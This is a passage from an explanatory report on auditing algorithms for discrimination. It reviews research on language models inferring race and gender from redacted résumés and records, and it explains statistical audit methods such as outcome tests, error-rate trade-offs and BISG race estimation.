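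Most advertisers could not do this themselves, because they don't know the race of everyone in their audience and Meta does not let housing advertisers target by gender. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets for them, using the estimates it already makes. Meta would then have to sort individual users by race, which its current system avoids. That would probably face the legal objections that Ho and Xiang describe for other race-conscious methods.

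### After court oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced what happened to the system after that. Austin's page, which Meta last updated in December 2023, still described the system in July 2026 and did not mention it ending. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last of which was revised in December 2024.

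The record is clearer for the limits on inputs. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for advertisers updated in May 2026, barred housing advertisers from targeting by age, gender or postcode and from using lookalike audiences. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, recorded that Meta still had special targeting restrictions for housing ads on 11 August 2026.

An advertiser can confirm the targeting restrictions by trying to select a gender for a housing ad. Advertisers can't see bid adjustments, so checking whether the Variance Reduction System still works would require running another set of paired ads, at about $40 a pair.

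## What can language models infer from redacted text?

A large language model can often infer a person's background from a single document, because the text it was trained on links ethnic groups with languages, hobbies and neighbourhoods. It needs no examples from the employer or lender that uses it, whereas Facebook's restricted audience tool needed a list of people before it could find patterns that stood in for gender. Redaction, a form of input certification that removes names and other explicit mentions from a text, therefore has to allow for the associations the model learned in training.

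The early warnings came from medicine. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. The models succeeded even on cropped and noisy images, though clinicians could not identify race from the scans. In a preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), the researchers warned that if a model used this ability to misclassify Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the same images. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam and colleagues (2022) found that models could also infer race from clinical notes with explicit mentions of it removed.

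Such inference doesn't always work. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, models predicted age and sex accurately but race poorly. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

### Résumés without names

Employers that redact résumés usually remove names, gender and nationality but leave hobbies and volunteering. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the remaining text reveals ethnicity and gender in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write one plain résumé for each. They then made versions of each résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, some of the Malay versions mentioned volunteering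 at a mosque, and some of the Indian women's versions mentioned Bharatanatyam, a classical dance. Each job had five versions for each of the eight groups plus the plain one, which made 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in total. All the résumés for a given job listed the same qualifications.

The researchers used 18 models and measured recovery with the F1 score, which combines how many members of a group a model finds with how often its labels are right. A perfect score is 1. Scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. A group of 32 human volunteers scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender once they had seen the whole section.

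To find out which details mattered, Tan and colleagues removed them one kind at a time and tested Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model:

| Details left in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
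| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Several weak clues together reliably reveal gender, as they do age in the purchase log. The experiment doesn't establish whether an employer could hide ethnicity simply by deleting the list of languages. Ethnicity seems to depend entirely on that list, but the experiment always removed it last, so it never tested whether the other details would have revealed ethnicity without it.

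Chen and Xiao (2026) ran that test in *Beyond the Name*. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. The versions of each résumé differed only in a few sentences about community involvement, activities and interests. These sentences suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, with cues at three levels from explicit to faint. With one unmarked version of each, there were 620 résumés in all. The models were allowed to answer that they could not determine the person's background.

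Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. Every model was right every time when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, the models' accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups. An auditor who tried only the weakest model would have concluded that the faint cues were harmless. Feldman and colleagues' certificate can likewise miss information that a stronger model would detect.

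These results show that deleting a language field, which software can do by rule, is not enough, because clues are also spread across ordinary sentences. Chen and Xiao conclude that an employer would have to cut whole passages.

### Did the models use what they inferred?

Both studies also measured hiring decisions, with different results. Tan and colleagues had each model compare every marked résumé with the plain version for the same job, counting a tie as half a win. The gap between the most and least successful groups' win rates averaged 6.5 percentage points. They also had the models score each résumé from 1 to 100, and recorded how often each group got the top score for a job. The gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 6.3 points. Chinese men usually ranked highest. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons and Malay women in the scoring.

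Chen and Xiao found almost no difference in scores. Any common effect of a minority background, relative to an Anglo one, was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. When asked for a yes-or-no shortlisting decision, most models recommended everyone. The models had easily recovered ethnicity, but it made no detectable difference to these decisions.

Comparisons of pairs of résumés initially seemed to show severe discrimination. When the instructions forbade ties, the models selected minority résumés at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones, less than half the traditional warning level of 0.8. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

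Factors unrelated to ethnicity strongly influenced the forced choices. The models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. They also preferred résumés with an additional section to those without one, choosing the longer résumé 58.8% to 63.4% of the time when the section suggested one of the five groups and 64.8% of the time when it was neutral.

A forced choice also exaggerates small preferences. Two candidates' shares must add up to 100%, so a ratio of 0.39 corresponds to about 28% against 72%. A model that rates two résumés almost equally still has to name one, and a very slight preference can produce the same choice every time. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how differently the models rated the candidates. But an employer with one vacancy also has to choose, and asking a model to pick between two equally good candidates may recreate the conditions that produced the gap.

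Forced choices cannot explain the gaps that Tan and colleagues found, because they allowed ties. Other differences between the studies might:

| Design | Tan and colleagues | Chen and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Base résumés | 100, for jobs in Singapore | 20, for jobs in Sydney |
| Models | 18, including commercial ones | 9, all open-weight |
| Listed languages | Varied by ethnicity | English only |
| Candidates | Had minor weaknesses | Met all mandatory requirements |
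| Main evidence from scores | How often each group got the top score | Average difference in points |

The choice of measure probably matters a lot. Suppose a model gives every Chinese version of a résumé 86 points and every Malay version 85. The average scores differ by only one point, but an employer that interviews only the top scorers would choose only Chinese versions.

Chen and Xiao also calculated how often each group got the top score, but the results were too uncertain to interpret, and the groups' ranking changed from model to model. With 20 base résumés, each résumé accounts for 5 percentage points of a group's rate, so a gap the size of the one Tan and colleagues found would have been hard to detect.

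The languages may also have affected the decisions directly. When Tan and colleagues varied only the stated language, all four models they tested chose the Chinese version most often. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, but a model might treat Mandarin as useful for working in Singapore. It might also prefer a robotics club to a dance group for a technical job. Tan and colleagues doubt that job relevance explains everything, because the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. Even so, a model can favour a word on a résumé without inferring ethnicity from it, and the outcomes alone don't show whether it made that inference.

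When the models had to explain each decision before making it, the average gap rose to 7.2 points in both of Tan and colleagues' tests, although some models improved.

### Proxies that require no inference

Chatbot conversations show more clearly how a proxy can work when a model has inferred little about the user. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from people who had reported their age, gender and other traits. They added a question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for in a new job, and recorded the answers of three open-weight models.

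The conversations revealed little about the users. Kimi K2.6, a larger model, guessed seven traits, but it did better than always naming the most common answer for only two, gender and English proficiency. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap averaged $342 and never exceeded $883, but recommendations for individual conversations differed by up to $20,000.

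The conversation's topic was the best predictor of the advice. One model recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower salaries after ones about budgets or job searches. Younger users talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics worked only for political questions.

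Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, found a similar effect in systems that choose which social media posts to show. Three models repeatedly picked 10 posts from a set of 100, seeing only the text. They favoured news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 or over and 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. This at least partly explains why the oldest posters were over-represented by 3.5 percentage points. Black posters were under-represented by 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on the model.

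In another version of the test, the models also saw the number of likes and followers. Adding each author's verified age, race and other traits made little difference to the models' choices. A rule that kept demographic data out of these models' inputs would therefore have had almost no effect on what they chose.

### When the guess is wrong

Models also guess people's traits when the text gives no basis for a guess. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the gender, race, social status, location and education of whoever wrote each one. GPT-5 nearly always declined, which was the right response, while GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 almost always guessed. Across the models, the guesses usually described a white, well-educated man of high status who lived in a city.

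Panda and colleagues then checked whether these guesses were related to the models' ordinary answers. For three models, they compared the ordinary answer to each question with answers written for a man and for a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer in meaning to the answer written for the gender the model had guessed. That is weak evidence that the guess influenced the answer, because the question's topic could have influenced both. A question about software might prompt a technical answer and also a guess that the user is male.

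The models guessed far less when instructed to abstain, without retraining. But this test counted the guesses that the models reported and did not measure whether their answers to users changed, so a regulator should not treat the instruction as proof that a model has stopped using such associations.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gives an example of confident error. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, wrote short answers to a question about happiness, and the youngest wrote the most formally. When Lee asked six models to match the answers with the students, DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 90% of trials. Its average stated confidence across the matching task was 88%. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly, but when it had to estimate the teenager's age without a list of options, it came within three years only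 26% of the time. Lee used only three texts, chosen because they defy stereotypes, so the results show how models can fail but not how often.

Measuring how well a model recovers redacted information counts a wrong guess as a success for privacy, but a wrong guess can still change how the model treats someone. Suppose a lender's model takes formal writing as a sign of age and charges formal writers more. If younger and older applicants write equally formally, the model's guesses about age are no better than chance, and the balanced error rate is 0.5, the best possible result for the certificate. Average prices are also the same for both age groups, so comparing outcomes by age finds no difference. But formal writers still pay more because the model infers that they are older. A paired test could detect this by submitting the same application in formal and casual language, but only if the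 tester thought to vary the style.

### Signals added by the writing software

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés, and the models can add clues that were not in the applicant's information. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 German job-matching profiles, which contained no names, genders or ethnicities, with 40 invented names and had several models write a résumé for every pairing. They then removed the names and personal details, converted gendered job titles to a common form, and trained a simple classifier to predict the original name's gender from word frequencies.

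The classifier was right 82.5% of the time for résumés by GPT-4o mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% for guessing. It could hardly tell whether the name was German or Turkish, and was right only 50% to 52% of the time across the three models.

The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, which all three models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini more often used *Fachmann*, which the researchers had already neutralised, and Gemini more often used *Profi*. A reader would be unlikely to notice anything wrong with any of these words, and a list of gendered terms would not include *Fachkraft* or *Profi*. An employer could add them to the list, but another model might use different words. A simpler precaution is for applicants to leave their names out of the request and add them afterwards.

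*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a basic classifier could infer patients' demographic traits from machine-written summaries of their clinical records, even though the summaries rarely mentioned those traits. The likely clues included patients' other illnesses, medications and social histories.

### How much does further redaction help?

A California law passed in 2022 requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision after reading a police report with names, explicit mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated their own redaction software, bc2, which prosecutors used in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. bc2 also removes addresses, neighbourhoods, hairstyles and eye colour, which the law does not require.

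The software did what the law asks. It missed a legally required item in only 3.3% of reports. The researchers then measured how well the remaining information predicted whether the arrested person was white, using 1,445 reports that recorded race. They had Grok 4.3 rate how strongly each kind of detail suggested that the person was not white, then combined the ratings in a statistical model. To represent each level of redaction, they left out the ratings for the details it removes. The results are areas under the curve, calculated within counties because prosecutors already know where they work:

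| Information available | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Whole report | 0.821 |
| After the redaction that the law requires | 0.702 |
| After bc2's wider redaction | 0.627 |
| County, alleged offence and basic features of the report | 0.529 |

If we take the last row as the minimum, the legal requirements remove about 41% of the racial information and bc2 removes about 66%. These figures assume the software finds everything it should. So a prosecutor's office could comply fully with the law, and a model could still often infer race from its reports. Walia and colleagues recommend that California add locations to the list. They would keep some other clues, such as a victim's exact words in African American Vernacular English, because prosecutors need them to understand the case.

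Walia and colleagues also trained a standard classifier on numerical summaries of the unredacted reports. It scored only 0.673, probably because 1,445 examples were too few to learn from. An auditor who relied on this classifier would have found less racial information in the full reports than Grok's ratings revealed after the legally required redaction. Anyone certifying a system's inputs can no longer rely on a small dataset to limit what a predictor can infer, because a language model has already learned the associations from other data.

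The study measures what a model can infer, which may be more or less than a prosecutor can infer. It does not show whether race affected any charging decision, a question the researchers have studied in a separate randomised trial.

Redaction can also remove information that a model needs. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced names, places and similar details with consistent placeholders in 11 standard tests. Scores fell by less than 5 percentage points on several tests, but by 22 to 47 points on one that required models to find answers in supplied documents. Consistent placeholders lowered scores less than blanks did, because a model could still tell two people apart. The two most capable of the five models tested lost the most points, though all five models are now old.

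### Newer models and longer reasoning

The strongest evidence on the newest models is about identifying who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to name the author of a single text without searching the web or seeing a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews for a machine learning conference, none of which had been public. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier.

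Desai and colleagues did not ask the models to infer race or sex, but a name often reveals both. The risk of being identified falls mainly on people who have published a lot online. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar, and in none of the reviews by people it rated as unknown. Most job applicants are probably closer to the unknown group, although their hobbies and volunteering may still reveal their ethnicity.

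Longer reasoning helped Fable 5.2 most with authors it rated as a little familiar. Its accuracy for these Reddit users rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. For users it rated as very familiar, accuracy was already 88% at the lowest setting and hardly changed.

Reasoning helps much less when the clue is a name. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), reasoning made Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.5 percentage points better at inferring race from names and counties, and Qwen3.5-Plus 0.2 points better. Some GPT models got worse because they named the majority group too often. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found gains of 1 to 3 points on the same kind of task. Auditors use this kind of inference to estimate race when nobody has recorded it.

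A model's size doesn't reliably predict what it can infer. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models usually inferred personal attributes better than smaller ones from the same family, but a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model outperformed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Size doesn't reliably predict behaviour either. Panda and colleagues found that some mid-sized models guessed users' traits more often than larger ones, and Tan and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and the gaps in its hiring decisions.

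Rewording a text partly protects its author from being identified. When Desai and colleagues had another model disguise the style of Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's success rate at naming their authors fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. For very familiar fiction writers, it still named the author of an average of 27.5 out of 34 stories, down from 32. An organisation can repeat such a test whenever a stronger model appears, but it can't redact copies it has already shared.

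## How is an outcome test done, and when does it mislead?

If redacted text still lets a model infer someone's race, an auditor has to check the model's decisions as well as its inputs. The simplest outcome test compares selection rates between groups. The auditor needs to know only each applicant's group and whether the lender approved them.

A gap in selection rates is good evidence of discrimination only if the groups are equally creditworthy. Equal rates can also mislead. If older applicants are safer borrowers on average, a lender that approves the same share of older and younger applicants may be holding the older ones to a higher standard. A company can also equalise shares without helping anyone, as Meta could under its target for housing ads.

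### How many people the auditor needs

Small samples produce large gaps by chance. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants regardless of age, and an auditor looks at 20 older and 20 younger ones. The ratio of the older group's approval rate to the younger group's will fall below 0.8 about 23% of the time. This is one reason American courts prefer tests of statistical significance to the 0.8 threshold, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022).

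Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an audit needs. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With equal numbers from two groups whose true selection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed from each group is

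$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The auditor needs about 385 people per group to detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, and about 6,700 per group to detect one between 5% and 4%. The selection-rate ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but the gap in percentage points is ten times smaller in the second, and the sample-size formula divides by the square of that gap. A very selective employer could therefore have a ratio of 0.8 for years before it had enough applications for anyone to detect the difference.

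Some comparisons need even more data because they use only part of the sample. An auditor comparing how often a lender refuses people who would have repaid, for instance, can count only those people. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues found that such a comparison needed about 1.6 times as many people as a comparison of selection rates.

### Comparing people of equal risk

An auditor can try to account for differences in creditworthiness by comparing applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit histories. If the lender also considered something the auditor can't see, such as savings, a gap may remain that has nothing to do with race. This is omitted-variable bias, which can affect the audit as well as the lender's model.

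Controlling for too many variables can hide discrimination. Suppose every applicant in a city has the same 10% risk of default, but a lender approves 80% of applicants in the north and 20% in the south. If 75% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants live in the north, the lender approves 65% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants. An auditor who compares applicants only within the north or within the south finds no racial gap. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) makes this point about redlining, where the neighbourhood is the means of discrimination.

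Comparing people of equal risk avoids this mistake. The auditor estimates each applicant's chance of default from everything known about them, then compares the approval rates of Black and white applicants who have the same estimated chance. In the example, all the applicants have the same risk, so this comparison still shows the 30-point gap.

The result is only as reliable as the risk estimates, which may depend on biased records and on guesses about the applicants the lender rejected.

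### Becker's test

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that doesn't require the auditor to know how creditworthy the applicants were. The auditor looks only at the people the lender approved and compares how often the older and younger ones repaid. If the older borrowers repaid more often, the lender may have approved only exceptionally safe older applicants. Researchers call this "the outcome test", although it is one of several ways to test outcomes.

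The difficulty is that a lender's standard applies to the marginal borrower, the riskiest person it is willing to approve, while the auditor observes the average borrower. For example, a lender approves everyone who has at least an 80% chance of repaying:

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying, safer half | 98% | 85% |
| Chance of repaying, riskier half | 60% | 60% |
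| Share approved | 50% | 50% |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 98% | 85% |

The lender applies the same standard to everyone, but an auditor using Becker's test would conclude that it discriminates against older people. This problem is called inframarginality, because most approved borrowers are well inside the margin.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show that the error can even reverse which group seems to face discrimination. In their example, police search 71% of drivers in a red group and 64% in a blue group, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Red drivers seem to face discrimination, since police search them more often and find contraband less often. They do face it if officers search red drivers who seem at least 30% likely to carry contraband and blue drivers who seem at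 least 35% likely. But the same four figures can arise if the red threshold is still 30% and the blue threshold is 25%, which means blue drivers face discrimination. In that case, guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group, so officers search a smaller share of blue drivers and find contraband more often when they do.

Gaebler and Goel (2024) prove in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that combining selection rates with Becker's test gives the right answer under the further assumption that one group is consistently the better risk. This means that the share of people from that group must rise steadily as the chance of repaying rises.

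Suppose the lender's standard for older applicants is no higher than its standard for younger ones. If older applicants are the better risk, their approval rate will be at least as high. If they are the worse risk, those approved will repay no more often than approved younger applicants. Either way, older applicants can't have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. So an auditor who finds both can conclude that the lender holds older applicants to a higher standard.

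Simoiu and colleagues' reversed example breaks the assumption because the blue group has more drivers at both extremes. Gaebler and Goel checked data on loans, law school applicants, bail decisions and police stops, and found that the assumption held approximately in all four. They could only estimate risk, and they could see loan repayment only for people who had received loans. When they applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found pervasive discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

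If the two comparisons disagree, the auditor learns little. In the table above, approval rates are equal, so the combined test rightly gives no evidence of discrimination. But a lender that did discriminate could also have equal approval rates.

### An audit of an online lender

An auditor can check a lender that sets a different price for each borrower by comparing its returns across groups. Suppose the lender makes one-year loans, recovers nothing when a borrower defaults and wants to earn an average of 8% from each group. It must charge 13.7% interest to a group with a 5% default rate and 20% to a group with a 10% default rate. If it mistakes the safer group for the riskier one and charges it 20%, it earns 14% from that group. An unusually high return from one group is therefore a sign that the lender overcharged its borrowers.

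Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, used this version of Becker's test to audit an American online lending platform. They had data on 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, including every variable the platform used to estimate risk, but the platform withheld its risk scores. Software made all approval and pricing decisions, without using race or gender. The platform inferred race using BISG and gender from first names.

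The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Black borrowers and men therefore got relatively favourable prices for their level of risk, and women got relatively unfavourable ones.

Coots and colleagues considered several explanations for the gaps. Caution on the lender's part does not seem to explain them. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform had aimed for higher returns from them. The gaps also remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted the loan they first requested, so they probably did not arise because these groups were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers.

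The most likely cause was error in the platform's risk model. Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same variables, also without race or gender. It underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's model seems to have made similar mistakes, since among people charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

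Adding race and gender corrected these errors. The area under the curve rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, but the researchers estimated that approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women, and that average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers. In Gillis's invented example about college attendance, adding race reduced the predicted risk of minority borrowers, so whether a blind model helps or harms a group depends on the data. Using the corrected model would be illegal because it would base each person's price partly on their race and gender.

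An inspector who certified the platform's inputs would have approved it and missed that it overcharged women. But the outcome test would miss discrimination by a lender that rejected some Black applicants at random and charged fair prices to everyone it accepted, because its returns would be the same for every group. Coots and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to pricing.

### Why error rates conflict

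Auditors can also compare how often a system makes mistakes about each group. The best-known dispute over this kind of test concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the defendants COMPAS rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white.

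Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with a formula that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1 - \text{FNR})$$

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of defendants rated high risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

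In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose a tool identifies 70% of future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it rates as high risk reoffend. For 1,000 defendants of each race, the results are:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Rated high risk | 595 | 455 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 238 | 182 |
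| False positive rate | 238/490 = 49% | 182/610 = 30% |

Chouldechova shows that such differences matter if high-risk defendants receive harsher penalties. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve on average 2.2 months longer than white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. Calibration means that, for example, 20% of the people in each group who receive a score of 20% go on to default. Their version of equal error rates requires that people who default have the same average score in both groups, and that people who repay do too.

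A short calculation shows the conflict. Let *p* be a group's default rate, *s*₁ the average score of those who default and *s*₀ the average score of those who repay. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score must equal its default rate:

$$p = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0, \quad\text{so}\quad p\,(1-s_1) = (1-p)\,s_0$$

If two groups have different values of *p* but the same *s*₁ and *s*₀, the equation can hold for both only when *s*₁ is 1 and *s*₀ is 0, which means the lender predicts every default perfectly. Without perfect prediction, the groups' default rates must be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The results apply to human judges and loan officers as well as algorithms.

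Unequal error rates don't prove that a system used race, because they can arise whenever base rates differ. A calibrated system can also be unfair. For example, a lender could ignore incomes and score everyone by their district's average default rate. If default rates within each district are the same for all races, the scores are calibrated, but the lender will turn away creditworthy people who live in poor districts. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't say which condition to prefer. A regulator has to choose one before the test. Otherwise, a company can report whichever measure it passes.

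### Paired tests

A paired test avoids the problem of differing base rates, because both applicants have the same qualifications. Economists have long used this method to test employers. In one field experiment with about 83,000 job applications, companies were 1.6 percentage points more likely to contact applicants with typically white names than those with typically Black names.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated that design with 14 language models. They created 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job postings, changing only the names, and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

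None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though with this many models tested, two of those results could be chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 explain the reversal, but they had only one earlier model to compare.

The overall gap also understates how often names changed the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15%. The difference favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the white name in about 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out. Losing an interview because of a name is unfair to an applicant even if someone else gains one for the same reason.

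Paired tests on other materials have given different results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports moderate race and gender disparities in how several models assessed applications for teaching jobs in a large school district. Tests that forced a choice between résumés showed that results also depend on how the tester asks the question.

The choice of signal may matter most. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. They signalled the user's race with a name, a dialect, a record of earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each signal changed the answers across all the questions.

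The type of signal affected the answers more than the race it indicated. The changes for Black and white users were almost identical when the signal was of the same type, with an average correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.66 when different types of signal indicated the same race. When giving legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to favour Black users with some signals and white users with others. An auditor who tests only names can therefore draw conclusions only about names. Dialect is harder to interpret because translating a question into African American Vernacular English changes its wording as well as what it suggests about the user.

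### Splitting a gap into its causes

A paired test holds qualifications fixed, so it can't explain a gap between real groups whose qualifications differ. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tries to divide such a gap into three parts. One part comes through qualifications (education and years of experience), and an employer may be able to justify it. Another comes through proxies (names and addresses). The rest is the direct effect of the protected attribute.

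Suppose a model gives men and women the same average score of 70. The researchers estimate what men would have scored if their qualifications, names and addresses had followed the same pattern as women's. If that estimate is 72, the direct effect favours men by 2 points. The other two paths together favour women by 2 points, perhaps because the women have more education. The total gap is zero, so an auditor comparing averages would find nothing wrong.

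For this analysis, researchers need to know how qualifications and names actually vary between groups, so résumés with invented details are unsuitable. Yu and colleagues used American population surveys and name records to generate 60,884 résumés for five occupations. They tested for gender and race in text résumés, images of résumés and images with photographs, using four models for each combination of occupation, attribute and format, which gave 120 cases.

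In 6 of the 120 cases, opposite effects cancelled out and left no detectable total gap, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have wrongly cleared the model. In another 6, the gap came only through qualifications, and the same auditor might have wrongly faulted the model.

In 49 of the 80 cases without a photograph, Yu and colleagues found a direct effect even though the résumés did not state gender or race. They conclude that the models inferred the attribute and used it. That seems too strong, because the models saw only the résumé, so any effect must have come through something written in it. The researchers merged some detailed variables into broader categories to make their estimates more stable. This may have discarded details, such as what a particular first name suggests about gender, and caused part of the proxy effect to be counted as direct.

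The division also depends on a judgement about which paths are acceptable, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this judgement may differ between countries and jobs. They have not yet tested the method on models with a known bias, so nobody knows how accurately it measures each path.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

Auditors often don't know which group each person belongs to. American lenders generally may not collect race for loans other than mortgages, and European data protection law restricts the collection of racial and ethnic data. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that many people also prefer not to give this information.

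BISG fills the gap with an estimate. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share a surname, taken from the census, then adjusts for where the person lives:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race})$$

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that white Americans are four times as likely as Black Americans to live in a certain area. If someone with that surname lives there, the probability that they are Black is 0.6 × 1/(0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4), or 27%. If Black Americans were instead four times as likely to live there, the probability would be 86%.

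This makes BISG least reliable for minorities who live in mostly white areas, which are often wealthier. Dasanaike compared BISG's estimates with the race North Carolina voters had reported. BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest.

Such errors can distort an audit. Suppose a lender approves 70 of 100 white applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants. Half of the Black applicants live in rich areas, where the lender approves 40 of 50, and half live in poor areas, where it approves 20 of 50. If BISG mislabels the 50 Black applicants in rich areas as white, the approval rates appear to be 73% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants, a gap of 33 points instead of the true 10. If BISG instead mislabelled 50 Black applicants at random, the measured gap would be about 7 points.

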